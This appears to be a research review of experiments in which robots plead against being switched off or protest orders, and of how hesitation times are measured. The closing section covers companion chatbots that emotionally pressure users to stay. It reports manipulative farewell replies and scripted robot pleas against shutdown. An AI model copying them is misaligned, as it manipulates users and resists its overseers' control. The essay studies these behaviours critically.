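It is tempting to conclude from the shocks and the hammer that authority matters more than sympathy, since people obeyed despite their discomfort. Milgram's own experiments support a more limited claim. He varied both how firmly the experimenter directed participants and how close they were to the learner, and the counts collected by Haslam and colleagues show that both mattered:

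| Version of Milgram's experiment | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, crying out | 25 of 40 |
| Participant has to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Experimenter leaves the room after telling the participant to continue | 9 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the strength of each shock | 1 of 40 |

Across 21 versions of the experiment, 49 per cent of participants went to the maximum shock when someone directed them to increase the level, and 12 per cent did when they chose the level themselves. But features of the learner and of the participant's relationship with him predicted obedience almost as well as those on the experimenter's side, so authority did not simply outweigh sympathy when the victim was human.

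People may have obeyed in the robot experiments because they felt little sympathy for the robots, rather than because the experimenter had strong authority. The iCat experiment also suggests this, because everyone complied even though the experimenter was in another room and never insisted. In Milgram's experiments, the experimenter lost most of his influence when he left the room.

Orders may also reduce sympathy directly. Caspar reports that people who shock someone under orders feel less empathy for the victim's pain, less guilt and less responsibility than people who are free to choose. If orders have the same effect when the victim is a robot, an instruction to switch it off could both give people a reason to ignore its plea and make the plea less moving.

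No published experiment seems to have varied the experimenter's pressure while keeping a robot's plea the same. The closest thing is the reassurance that undecided participants received in Debrecen, but the researchers didn't measure its effect. Researchers could test the effect of pressure by having the Nao make the same plea to everyone and randomly assigning participants to receive either a single instruction or an instruction followed by Milgram's prods. If the prods cut the share of people who left the robot on from 30 to 5 per cent, about 35 people in each group would be enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

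Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, put a humanoid robot in the experimenter's role and had it tell participants to shock another person. According to the news service Science in Poland, 90 per cent of participants pressed all ten buttons on the shock generator with either a robot or a human experimenter, and two people withdrew from each group. In the switch-off experiments, the robot was at most the participant's equal. A robot that had been giving the orders might be harder to switch off, even if its plea were no more moving.

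## Shutdown without a plea, and a plea without a shutdown

A person whose robot begs to stay on faces both a request and the prospect of ending something. The prospect alone seems to stop few people, since Horstmann and colleagues found that almost everyone whose Nao stayed silent tried to switch it off. Several other experiments include only one of these. In one experiment, people switched off a robot that had asked for nothing, and in others a robot pleaded about something other than being switched off.

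### An arm that collapses or folds up

In *It was Tragic*, Agam Oberlender and Hadas Erel of Reichman University in Israel studied the shutdown itself, using an industrial robot arm with no face or voice. Forty students, one at a time, spent about two minutes sorting screws by length while the arm leaned over and scanned the screws, as if it were following the work. The researcher then asked the student to press the arm's power switch to "prevent overheating".

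For half of the students, all the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors stopped, a movement the researchers designed to look like falling asleep.

In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 20 students who saw the arm collapse described the movement in negative terms, such as "lifeless" or "dying". Of the 20 who saw it fold up, 17 used neutral terms, such as "resting" or "going to sleep", and three used negative ones. One student said of the collapse, "It was tragic. It was kind of sad." Another said the arm had "looked helpless". A student who saw it fold up said the movement "calmed me down". Eighteen of the students who saw the collapse wanted a different shutdown movement, and their suggestions closely resembled the slow fold, which they had never seen.

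Oberlender and Erel conclude that all 40 students anthropomorphized the movement, meaning they described it in human terms. This overstates the evidence, because some of the remarks would suit an ordinary machine. The neutral remarks include "It gently returned to its place", which someone could say of a garage door, and the negative ones include "I thought it broke down for a moment." People also say that a phone has died without thinking it was ever alive. Just before the interview, the students had filled in the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard set of rating scales for robots, which includes a scale from "dead" to "alive". This may have encouraged talk of death, but it can't explain the difference between the groups, because both filled it in.

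People also use such language about robots they have never met. *It was Tragic* describes an earlier analysis of Twitter posts about hitchBOT, a robot that hitchhiked through several countries until vandals destroyed it. The posts included words such as "killing" and "murdered". They suggest that a robot's end can make people think of death even without a plea, but they don't show whether people would hesitate to cause that end themselves.

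The questionnaire ratings, out of five, were higher when the arm folded up:

| | Arm collapsed | Arm folded up | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 3.49 | 3.84 | .055 |
| Animacy | 2.68 | 3.09 | .019 |
| Intelligence | 3.05 | 3.61 | .015 |

The p values in the table are recalculated from the published test statistics. The paper reports values below .01 for animacy and intelligence, which fit only a one-sided test (one that checks for a difference in a single direction). With the usual two-sided test, those two differences are still significant, but the difference in likeability just misses the threshold for significance.

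The group that spoke of death rated the arm as less alive, which is surprising if they spoke of death because they saw it as a living thing. The ratings may describe only the last thing the students saw (a limp machine or a graceful movement). Either way, ratings collected after a shutdown are a poor guide to how alive the robot seemed when the person reached for the switch. Bartneck's team had the same problem in Kyoto, where people also rated the robot after turning it off.

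None of this shows that the students were reluctant to press the switch. Until they pressed it, both groups had the same experience, so the way the arm shut down could only affect how they felt afterwards. The researchers filmed the sessions but report no hesitation times and mention no refusals. They also worded their request to the students so that switching the arm off sounded good for the arm. Someone who had watched the arm collapse might hesitate the next time, but each student switched it off only once. Oberlender and Erel recommend studying how people react after several shutdowns.

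In the three switch-off experiments, too, participants had seen little or nothing of the shutdown when the timing stopped. If the shutdown slowed them down, it was because of what they expected to happen.

### A tower the robot had built

In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, Briggs and Scheutz (2014) had a Nao robot plead for a tower of drinks cans instead of for itself. The participants, students at Tufts University in the United States, first watched the robot put the last can on a red tower and heard it say, "It took me a long time and I am very proud of it." The participants then tested how well the robot understood spoken commands by ordering it to knock down towers. Knocking down one of the three towers was enough to complete the task, although the instructions said that more would be better. Participants could therefore spare the red tower without breaking any rule.

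If the participant ordered the robot to knock down the red tower, it said, "Look, I just built the red tower!" After a second order, it said, "But I worked really hard on it!" After a third, it said, "Please, no!", knelt with its head in its hand and made sobbing noises. After a fourth order, it walked slowly to the tower with its head down and knocked it over, making sobbing noises again.

In the first experiment, ten people met this robot and ten met one that obeyed every order without protest. A second experiment repeated only the protest condition. In a third, one robot built the tower while another watched, and participants then gave their orders to the watching robot, which objected on the builder's behalf. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz later compared a spoken protest with a written one, which appeared on a laptop screen after a beep, in *When Robots Object* (2015).

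| The robot's response to the order | Participants who spared the red tower |
|---|---|
| Obeyed without protest | 0 of 10 |
| Protested about its own tower, first experiment | 4 of 10 |
| Protested about its own tower, second experiment | 7 of 12 |
| Protested about another robot's tower | 7 of 14 |
| Protested aloud, 2015 | 8 of 21 |
| Protested in writing, 2015 | 11 of 21 |

The second experiment is usually reported as eight of 13, but the table leaves out one of the eight. That person never ordered the robot to knock down the red tower and so never heard it protest, as Briggs and Scheutz noted in *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress* (2012), their first report of this work.

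The first experiment is weak evidence by itself. Its published p value of .043 comes from a one-sided test, and the two-sided value is about .09. But across the first three experiments, 18 of the 36 people who heard a protest spared the tower, while none of the ten people with the obedient robot did. If the protest had no effect, the chance that all 18 would be among those who heard it is about three in a thousand. The size of the effect is less certain, because with only ten people in the comparison group, up to 31 per cent of people might spare the tower without any protest.

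A robot can therefore get people to give way even when it isn't facing a shutdown. The rate of 50 per cent is higher than in 2018, when 30 per cent left the pleading Nao on, but chance could explain the difference (p ≈ .07). People gave way about as often when the robot objected on another robot's behalf as when it objected on its own.

Many more people hesitated than did what the robot asked. In the first experiment, eight of the ten people who heard the protest redirected the robot to another tower, and the other two had left the red tower until last, so had no other to choose. At least four of the eight later came back and had the robot knock the red tower down. Some participants tried to bargain, although their instruction sheet listed the only four commands the robot understood. One offered, "I will help you rebuild it." Another rebuilt a fallen yellow tower in front of the red one,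 hoping to trick the robot into knocking down both.

### Sympathy or giving up

Sparing the tower doesn't necessarily mean that people sympathized with the robot. Participants in a switch-off experiment can press the switch whatever the robot says, but here the robot had to carry out the order itself, so its protest was also a refusal. Participants had no indication that it would obey on the fourth attempt, so someone who had given the order twice without result might sensibly try another tower. Briggs and Scheutz recorded how far the protest had escalated before each person gave up, but they did not publish these figures. If most people stopped after the first mild objection, the sobbing can't have mattered much.

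The protest made people less comfortable. On a nine-point scale, those who heard it in the first experiment rated their comfort with ordering the red tower's destruction at 5.0, compared with 8.5 for those whose robot obeyed without protest. However, Briggs and Scheutz found no significant difference in comfort between people who insisted and people who gave way. They could easily have missed a difference in groups this small, but the result doesn't support the idea that people spared the tower because they felt worse about destroying it.

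In the second experiment, people who had the robot knock down the tower were more inclined than those who spared it to think that someone was controlling the robot remotely (7.6 against 4.4 out of nine). Suspecting a hidden operator may weaken a plea, but participants answered the question afterwards, when believing in an operator may have helped them feel better about what they had done. The difference did not reappear in the third experiment. Participants in that experiment rated the robot as more autonomous than those in the second had, but were no more likely to spare the tower.

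People also gave way to written protests, so a voice isn't necessary. More people gave way to the text than to the speech, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .54). Briggs and colleagues conclude that speech is probably slightly more effective, though their counts suggest the opposite. The data are compatible with an advantage of up to 16 percentage points for speech or 44 for writing.

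The medium may have affected the reasons people gave. Of the six people who explained why they gave way to the spoken protest, four mentioned the robot's emotional display. Of the 11 who gave way to the written protest, ten mentioned the robot's reluctance and one mentioned its crying posture. Similarly, some of the people who left the Nao on in 2018 pitied it and others did not want to act against its will, so either reason can apparently be enough.

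Even when the protest was written, the robot knelt with its head in its hands and the screen showed a crying face made of punctuation marks. Briggs and colleagues doubt that these cues had much influence. They point to an earlier experiment in which appearance made little difference, although one of the robots was a Roomba-style machine that couldn't make such gestures. They also acknowledge that they never tested a robot that refused without giving a reason, so it is unclear whether people responded to the robot's argument or just to its unwillingness. Words may not be necessary, since Wieringa's participants chose a boring task over shaking a robot that only made pitiful sounds.

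### Watching someone else overrule a robot

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), children watched an adult overrule a robot, whereas participants in the tower experiments decided for themselves whether to insist. According to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*, the idea came from a closet scene in a film the researchers had watched together, and the 90 children, from Seattle, took part in 2007. Thirty were aged 9, thirty were 12 and thirty were 15.

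Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. It talked about an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, which 94 per cent of the children gave. A second experimenter then interrupted the robot's turn in the game and told it to go into a closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it had not finished its turn. The experimenter replied that Robovie was "just a robot" and that it made no difference to a robot. Robovie said this hurt its feelings, but the experimenter led it away by the arm. At the closet door, Robovie said it was scared: "It's dark in there, and I'll be all by myself."

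In interviews straight afterwards, 54 per cent of the children said it was not all right to have put Robovie in the closet. Among the 9-year-olds 57 per cent said so, compared with 70 per cent of the 12-year-olds and 37 per cent of the 15-year-olds. Almost all the children (98 per cent) said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet, and none objected to putting a broom away.

Kahn and colleagues also used a stricter test of moral judgement. A child had to say that the act was wrong, say that it would still be wrong in a country where people usually did it, and give fairness or harm as the reason. Thirty-one per cent met this standard for Robovie and 74 per cent for a person.

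Seventy-three per cent of the children said it was wrong to stop Robovie's turn in the game, more than objected to putting it in the closet, and 88 per cent agreed with its complaint that stopping its turn was unfair. Some may have adopted Robovie's argument, since 35 per cent of the reasons for not putting it in the closet concerned fairness, compared with 10 per cent of the reasons for not putting a person there. But every child heard Robovie object, so the experiment can't show how many would have disapproved if it had stayed silent. Comparing Robovie with the broom doesn't answer this either, because the children hadn't played a game with the broom or hugged it.

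Someone can also think that an adult has treated a robot badly without believing that the robot's wishes should prevail. Only 14 per cent of the children said that a person could not own Robovie, and only 11 per cent said that a person could not sell it.

Over half of the children later said that putting Robovie in the closet was wrong, but only 3 or 4 per cent said anything while it was happening, and some of those remarks were exclamations such as "Woah!" More than half looked at the first experimenter, perhaps to see how that adult would react. The children had little time to object, and objecting would have meant contradicting an adult in charge. Many were reluctant to contradict even the robot; 58 per cent had not corrected Robovie when it got the colour of their shoes wrong. In the interview, by contrast, an adult asked for their opinion and they could disapprove without consequence.

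Neither the children's silence nor their disapproval shows whether they would have put Robovie in the closet themselves. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask them to do it. It is also unclear how adults would judge the scene. The 15-year-olds were the least disapproving, but Kahn and colleagues warn that adolescents may be the most sceptical age group.

### The request and the ending

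In the first tower experiment and the 2018 Nao experiment, 51 of the 52 people whose robot raised no objection knocked down the tower or tried to switch the robot off. When the robot objected, between 30 and 58 per cent of each group held back. The objection therefore explains most of the decisions to spare a robot or its tower, whether people responded to its reasons, its distress or simply its unwillingness.

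An abrupt shutdown can upset people even when the robot has asked for nothing, and a gentler movement makes the shutdown easier to watch. No experiment has shown that this discomfort stops people from pressing a switch. However, participants in the studies without a plea had known the robot for only a few minutes, and no one warned them that switching it off would erase anything. More people might hesitate if switching off a silent robot would permanently erase its memory. The iCat experiment didn't test this, because every iCat pleaded.

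It is also unclear whether a plea is more effective when the robot faces shutdown. The tower experiments suggest that a plea can work without that threat, and a chatbot that objects to a farewell also pleads without facing a shutdown. But the tower robot protested for longer than the 2018 Nao and physically held up the task, so comparing the two could hide any extra effect that the threat of shutdown gave the Nao's plea.

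A fairer comparison would use the same Nao, the same frightened voice and a switch that the participant controls. The robot could say it was afraid of the dark, then ask half the participants not to switch it off and the other half not to switch off a lamp. If people left the lamp on as often as the robot, the fear of ending something would add little to the plea's effect. If they left the robot on much more often, the prospect of shutting it down would matter when it pleads, even though that prospect stops hardly anyone when the robot is silent.

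## What the seconds of hesitation measure

The researchers in the three switch-off experiments started and stopped their clocks at different moments, and their best-known averages cover different groups of people:

| | Clock started | Clock stopped | People who left the robot on | Best-known average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | At the instruction | Dial fully at "off" | None | 34.5 seconds (eight people with the clever, agreeable robot) |
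| Horstmann and colleagues | At the end of the plea, or of the invitation if the robot stayed silent | First push on the button | Left out | 14.4 seconds (14 people whose task-only robot pleaded) |
| Őrsi and colleagues | At the end of the plea | Start of a press or a spoken decision, by stopwatch | Included | 19.6 seconds (all 106 people) |

Ranking these three times makes no sense because 34.5 and 14.4 seconds come from the slowest group in each experiment, while 19.6 seconds is the average for all participants in Debrecen.

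A fairer comparison includes everyone who heard a plea and then switched the robot off. They averaged 19.0 seconds with the iCat, 10.0 with the 2018 Nao and about 14 with the Nao in Debrecen. The iCat figure still includes the robot's begging and about 1.5 seconds for turning the dial. An ordinary speaker would need about seven seconds to say the 17 words of begging that Bartneck and colleagues quote. Subtracting both leaves about 11 seconds, so the iCat participants may not have been the most hesitant, even though their experiment has the longest published time. This estimate is rough because the robot may have begged for longer and some people may have reached for the dial while it was still speaking.

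Part of the remaining time is also just the few seconds anyone needs to reach for a switch. Only the 2018 experiment gives an idea of how long that takes. People whose robot stayed silent took 4.7 seconds to switch it off, so nearly half of the ten seconds people took after a plea would probably have passed without one.

### Seven reasons to pause

A person may pause before switching off a robot for at least seven reasons, though Bartneck and colleagues took long pauses as a sign that the robot seemed alive. For each reason, the table lists an observation that would help distinguish it from the others.

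| Reason for the pause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The robot seems alive | People who rated it as more alive before the instruction wait longer, whatever it says |
| Empathy | A plea that mentions fear delays people more than an equally unexpected request with a practical reason, and delays compassionate people most |
| Surprise | Any unexpected remark delays people as much as a plea, and a warning that the robot may speak removes the delay |
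| Curiosity | People watch the robot and wait for more, then press once they know it has finished |
| Fear of breaking costly equipment | People wait as long before switching off an expensive machine that doesn't talk, and less long if they hear that it is cheap |
| Doubt about what the experimenter wants | People look round for the experimenter or ask a question, and hearing the instruction again ends the pause |
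| Difficulty with the button | The delay is the same when the robot is silent, and it disappears with practice |

Several of these causes of hesitation can delay the same person, and a plea can trigger most of them at once. Randomly assigning people to a pleading or a silent robot controls for an awkward button, which slows both groups equally. But it can't separate empathy from surprise, curiosity or doubt, because the plea may cause all of them.

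Difficulty with the button probably added little to the 2018 hesitation times. Eight people needed between four and seven attempts to switch the robot off, but timing stopped at the first push, even if that push landed on the robot's hand or head.

In Debrecen, 51 of the 106 participants expressed surprise in the interviews. Another 20 expressed enthusiasm or motivation, and one person said they were "curious to see what would happen". Őrsi and colleagues do not relate these answers to hesitation times. Surprise could easily explain a few extra seconds, but it is a poor explanation for a half-minute wait, because by then a person has had time to take in the robot's request. A wait that long more likely comes from a difficult decision or a wish to see what the robot does next.

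### A toy bug called Frank

Two experiments in which people had to hit a robot with a mallet provide better evidence about what hesitation means, although neither robot pleaded.

In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked 101 people to strike a Hexbug Nano, an insect-like toy robot cheap enough for every participant to get one. They wanted to know whether people hesitate out of empathy or only to avoid damaging something valuable.

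Each participant first watched the toy, which either ran about or lay still. A third of the participants learned nothing more about it. Another third read that its name was Frank, that it was friendly but easily distracted, and that its favourite colour was red. The rest read that "this object" had been around the laboratory for months, had recently got out of the building and had behaved oddly ever since. The experimenter then put the toy on a board with a magnet to hold it still, brought out a mallet and told the participant to strike the toy.

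Hesitation time ran from the end of the instruction until the participant struck the toy. If participants had misheard and asked, for example, whether they should "track" the toy, timing began after the answer. A question such as "Will it hurt him?" did not restart the timing, so the time spent on it counted as hesitation.

People took 5.4 seconds on average to hit Frank and 6.1 seconds to hit the toy with the adventurous past, compared with 3.5 seconds when there was no story. Both differences are just significant in a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give p values of about .09. The effect was much clearer among people whose toy had lain still:

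| | No story | Either story |
|---|---|---|
| Toy lay still | 2.6 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
| Toy ran about | 4.4 seconds | 5.1 seconds |

The difference in the top row is still significant after correcting for four comparisons, but the difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance.

Movement made no significant difference overall to how long people hesitated. This is a problem for the idea that hesitation measures how alive the toy seems. Movement makes things seem alive, so people should have waited longer before hitting a toy that had run about. Darling and colleagues suggest that some participants disliked insects, or that the toy's simple movements disappointed people who had just read about its character.

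Participants also filled in a standard empathy questionnaire. The half with more empathic concern, a tendency to feel compassion for others, waited 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for the other half (p < .005). Hesitation was not significantly related to participants' tendency to identify with fictional characters or to their tendency to become distressed when others suffer.

Among people whose toy had lain still, those with more empathic concern tended to wait longer if they had read a story (a correlation of .37) but not if they hadn't (−.12). This is evidence against the explanation that compassionate people are simply more careful with other people's property, because then they should have been slower with or without a story. Darling and colleagues conclude that empathy at least partly explains why people hesitated.

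This cautious conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers examined these correlations only where the story had made the biggest difference, among about 50 people, and the test of whether the story changed the relationship was only just significant (p < .044). Participants filled in the questionnaire after using the mallet, so holding back may have led some to describe themselves as more compassionate. A correlation of .37 also accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation in how long people hesitated, so most of it may have other causes.

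### Asking people why they paused

In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, Riddoch and Cross looked for those other causes by interviewing 65 people right after a similar task. The participants lived in Glasgow and were aged 18 to 83, a much wider range than in the switch-off experiments.

Each person spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall. They drew it, watched it mime activities such as vacuuming, and put together a shopping list with it. Later the experimenter gave them safety goggles and a metal mallet, told them that this Pepper was shatterproof, and asked them to give it "one hard hit on the head". The researchers timed the hesitation from the end of the instruction until the participant began to stand up, when the experimenter stopped them. Anyone who objected was told that it was just part of the experiment. The researchers counted three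 objections as a refusal, and three people refused.

A short hesitation time is weak evidence that a person was indifferent. Most people stood up within 25 seconds, and 44 did so without protest. But 37 people said in the interviews that they had not wanted to hit the robot and had agreed because they thought the experiment required it, and 31 felt relieved that they didn't have to.

People described many different thoughts during the pause:

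| What they were thinking about | People |
|---|---|
| Taking in the task | 30 |
| The cost of the robot | 25 |
| The mallet, which some had expected to be a plastic fake | 18 |
| What they were supposed to do | 13 |
| Whether the robot would react | 13 |
| How to do the most damage | 7 |
| Whether the instruction was a joke | 6 |
| Whether this was a test of their morality | 4 |

Feelings about the robot were common too. Thirty-three people spoke of Pepper as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain. Sixteen felt some connection with it. Twenty-four felt torn, usually because they knew it was a machine but were still upset.

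The interviews are therefore consistent with Darling and colleagues' conclusion that empathy plays a part, but they show that timing a pause isn't enough to tell pity from other motives. Three people worried that they might have to pay for repairs. Another participant took the claim that Pepper was unbreakable as a challenge and spent the pause planning how to break it.

Participants' explanations for why they paused may be wrong, like any explanations people give afterwards. If Reeves and Nass are right that people respond to machines automatically, participants may not know why they paused. They may also find it easier to admit worrying about money than pitying a machine. A second person checked how the answers were sorted for only a small part of the interviews.

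A bigger limitation is that the paper reports how many people gave each reason but does not relate the reasons to the hesitation times. If 30 people each needed two seconds to take in the task, and five people each hesitated for 20 seconds because they felt sorry for the robot, the first reason would be more common but pity would account for more of the total time (100 seconds against 60).

The mix of reasons for hesitating also depends on what people have to do. The instruction to hit Pepper was a long speech that included a strange story, and a mallet can obviously break things. Someone who only has to press a button has less to take in and less damage to fear. The iCat experiment is a partial exception because people were warned that the robot's memory would be erased.

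*Investigating the effect of cardio-visual synchrony* (2023) reports the rest of the Pepper experiment. The robot's lights pulsed either in time with the participant's heartbeat or 20 per cent more slowly, and the researchers expected the matching rhythm to make people like the robot more and hesitate longer. It did neither, and the paper questions whether reluctance to hit a robot is a good measure of attachment. The interviews justify that doubt, but the comparison between the groups does not, because if the lights created no attachment, even a perfect measure would have shown no difference.

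### Guessing what the experimenter wants

Some people who paused in front of Pepper were trying to work out what the study was about. Three thought of Milgram, and one wanted to cooperate but suspected that "it could be an experiment on compliance". Psychologists use the term demand characteristics for cues that let participants guess what the experimenter wants and act accordingly.

Switch-off experiments contain strong cues of this kind. A robot that has been chatting about pizza or landscapes suddenly begs to stay on, while cameras run or an experimenter waits behind a partition. Many participants must suspect that the study is about the plea. Those who think it tests compassion may wait longer to avoid looking heartless, while those who think it tests obedience may switch the robot off at once. A participant in Glasgow who had taken part in many experiments said, "I've always just done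 what I'm told."

People are more likely to guess what is expected of them when instructions are unclear. In the 2018 experiment, participants disagreed about whether the experimenter had asked them to switch the robot off or had left the choice to them, and anyone who was unsure had to decide which was meant while standing at the switch.

Researchers could estimate the risk of demand characteristics by describing the procedure to people who don't take part and asking them how a participant is supposed to behave. If these outsiders expected people to wait longer after a plea, participants could have guessed the same and played along. That wouldn't prove they had, because the outsiders might be good at predicting sincere behaviour. But if the outsiders had no idea what to expect, demand characteristics would be a less likely explanation for the hesitation.

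### When some people never press

Even a perfectly timed experiment has to deal with people who never press the switch. Suppose ten people hear a plea, and seven of them press after 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 16 seconds. The other three still haven't pressed when the experimenter returns after two minutes. The average depends on what the researchers do with those three:

| Treatment of the three people | Mean | Median |
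|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 8.0 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Give them one second more than the slowest press | 10.7 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Give them the full two minutes | 41.6 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Treat their times as censored | Depends on further assumptions | Between 8 and 10 seconds |

The median is the middle value when the times are in order, so half the group is faster and half is slower.

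Leaving out people who never switched the robot off, as Horstmann and colleagues did, can even reverse a comparison. Suppose that three of ten people who heard the plea left the robot on, and the other seven switched it off after eight seconds on average. If ten people with a silent robot all switched it off, after nine seconds on average, the plea would seem to have made people faster, although it had stopped three in ten from switching the robot off at all.

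Assigning a maximum time to people who never act keeps them in the sample, but the mean then depends on a number the researchers chose. Darling and colleagues gave anyone who did not strike the toy one second more than the longest time they had measured. The choice of number didn't affect their statistical tests, which used only the order of the times, because any larger number would also have put these people last. It did affect their averages in seconds, and they don't report how many people received the assigned time.

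If the researchers treat the three times as censored at 120 seconds, they can track the share of the group that has not yet pressed. In the example, that share falls to 50 per cent after 8 seconds and 30 per cent after 16, then stays there until the experimenter returns.

Calculating a mean would require an assumption about what happens after two minutes. A simple one is that anyone who hasn't pressed yet is equally likely to do so in each second that follows. The estimated mean is then the group's total waiting time divided by the number of presses, which is 416 ÷ 7, or about 59 seconds. But the assumption fits this group badly, because seven people pressed in the first 16 seconds and nobody did in the next 104.

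The three may not have been hesitating. If a person decides after three seconds to leave the robot on, there is no later press for a statistical model to predict. Censoring suits people who are still undecided when the observation ends, so researchers need to know who has already decided. Őrsi and colleagues recorded spoken decisions, but their average of 19.6 seconds combines these with button presses. It would be more informative to report what share of people had pressed, declined or asked for help after 10, 30 and 60 seconds.

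The median also changes less than the mean when one person is very slow. If the slowest of the seven people who pressed had taken 86 seconds instead of 16, their mean would rise from 8 to 18 seconds, while the median would stay at 7. One slow person affects the mean more in a small group. Someone who waits an extra 100 seconds adds 12.5 seconds to the mean of a group of eight, the size of the iCat's slowest group, but less than one second to the mean of the 106 people in Debrecen.

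### What a sound measure would need

Researchers could solve the timing problem by recording several moments: the end of the instruction, the end of the plea, the first movement towards the switch, the first touch and the shutdown itself. Anyone could then calculate the interval they needed and compare it with earlier work. The robot's software can log when the robot stops speaking, and two people can time the rest from video with the sound off, so that they don't know whether the robot pleaded. Darling and colleagues had two people time the sessions in which participants asked questions, and the two sets of measurements agreed almost perfectly.

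Participants should practise with the switch before the robot speaks. This would remove most of the difficulty with using it and show how long each person normally takes, which researchers could subtract from the later time. Everyone should also have the same time limit, and researchers should publish every individual time, or at least the medians, alongside the number of people who never pressed the switch.

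Even with better timing, researchers would need comparison groups that differ in one respect at a time to explain the pause. One robot could stay silent, another could make a startling remark that asks for nothing, a third could ask to stay on because it is still saving a file, and a fourth could say it is afraid. If people waited longest for the robot that said it was afraid, neither surprise nor a conflicting request could fully explain the difference, and empathy would become a much more plausible explanation. Researchers could also tell half of each group that the robot is cheap and that switching it off can't damage it, to see how much of the delay comes from worry about the equipment.

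To test the animacy explanation, researchers would have to ask participants to rate how alive the robot seems before they hear the instruction. The question might make people think of the robot as alive, so a random half of the participants should skip it. Afterwards, an interviewer could ask everyone why they paused and what they thought the study was about, and the researchers could compare the answers with how long each person paused.

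They could start that comparison without a new experiment, because Riddoch and Cross have made their data freely available. If the files link each person's interview to their hesitation time, anyone can check whether the 25 people who worried about the cost of the robot waited longer than the 16 who felt a connection with it.

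## Requests from chatbots and from AI models facing retirement

Most people who talk to machines today talk to software, which has no body and no off button within reach. Briggs and colleagues found that people gave way to a written protest about as often as to a spoken one, but their robot was also kneeling in front of its tower, so the result may not apply to chatbots. Among everyday software, the closest match to the pleading robots is companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Some of these chatbots object when the user says goodbye.

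### Apps that object to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular companion apps with 200 short conversations each. GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, played the user. After four exchanges it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two coders classified the app's reply.

When replying to a farewell, PolyBuzz pressured the user to stay 59 per cent of the time, Talkie 57 per cent, Replika 31 per cent, Character.ai 27 per cent and Chai 14 per cent. Flourish, an app designed for mental wellness, never did. The researchers' average of 37 per cent excludes Flourish, and the rate for all 1,200 replies is 31 per cent. Their abstract calls the farewells "real", but a program held the conversations and the farewells came from a prepared list.

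Much of this pressure was milder than the robots' pleas. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and made up about a third of the pressuring replies. About a fifth of the pressuring replies, or 8 per cent of replies to all farewells outside Flourish, implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Many users would never see such a reply, because people said goodbye in only 12 to 23 per cent of conversations in three other data sets the researchers examined.

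### Curiosity holds people longer than a plea

The researchers then tested whether the pressure works. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion that ran on GPT-4, and then send it a farewell. Participants knew that after Jessie's reply they could leave or keep chatting. The reply was one of six fixed messages, chosen at random:

| Jessie's reply | Mean time before leaving | Mean number of further messages |
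|---|---|---|
| "Goodbye and take care" (control) | 15.9 seconds | 0.2 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 41.7 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 seconds | 1.0 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55.1 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63.3 seconds | 1.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 97.8 seconds | 3.6 |

All five kinds of pressure kept people longer than the control did. The abstract's figure of "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages after the last reply in the table, and is so large partly because people in the control group had almost nothing to answer. The largest effect on time was about sixfold.

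The reply most like a robot's plea began "I exist solely for you" and kept people only 26 seconds longer than the control. It had the shortest average of the five replies, although its difference from "You're leaving already?" is far too small to matter. The promise of one more thing, which doesn't mention the chatbot's feelings, kept people more than twice as long as the plea. The standard deviation after the plea was 91 seconds, so a minority who stayed for several minutes probably account for much of its average.

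De Freitas and colleagues read about 50 conversations for each kind of pressure, all from people who had sent at least one more message. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, so staying longer didn't mean giving way. After the plea, more than half answered politely, a fifth pushed back and only one person seemed curious. One participant wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The polite replies resemble the apologies people made to the iCat before they turned the dial.

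Participants also rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt when they read the reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers used these ratings to estimate which feelings explained the extra engagement. Curiosity explained part of it after the "one more thing" reply. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after every kind of pressure, but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people wrote a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained any of the extra engagement.

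The result for guilt is less certain than the times. Participants gave their ratings after the chat, so arguing with Jessie could have made them angry, rather than anger making them argue, and some people may be reluctant to admit feeling guilty towards a chatbot. They had also known Jessie for only 15 minutes. In another experiment, the researchers found that "one more thing" worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, but they did not repeat this test with the plea, where a longer relationship seems more likely to matter.

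A plea can also put people off. When 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges, those who saw "Please don't leave" rated how inclined they were to stop using such an app at 70 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye and 43 for "one more thing".

These results make curiosity a more plausible explanation for why people wait a long time before switching off a robot, as they did after the task-only Nao's outburst in 2018. They don't rule out sympathy in that case, because the Nao said it was afraid of being switched off, whereas Jessie only asked for company.

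### Leaving a chat ends nothing

Closing a chat does nothing to the program, and the user can carry on the next day, so someone who leaves has no reason to think they have destroyed anything. The app is asking for the user's time. Staying takes a minute or two, and the user can still leave afterwards. The experiment therefore has no equivalent of a leave-on rate.

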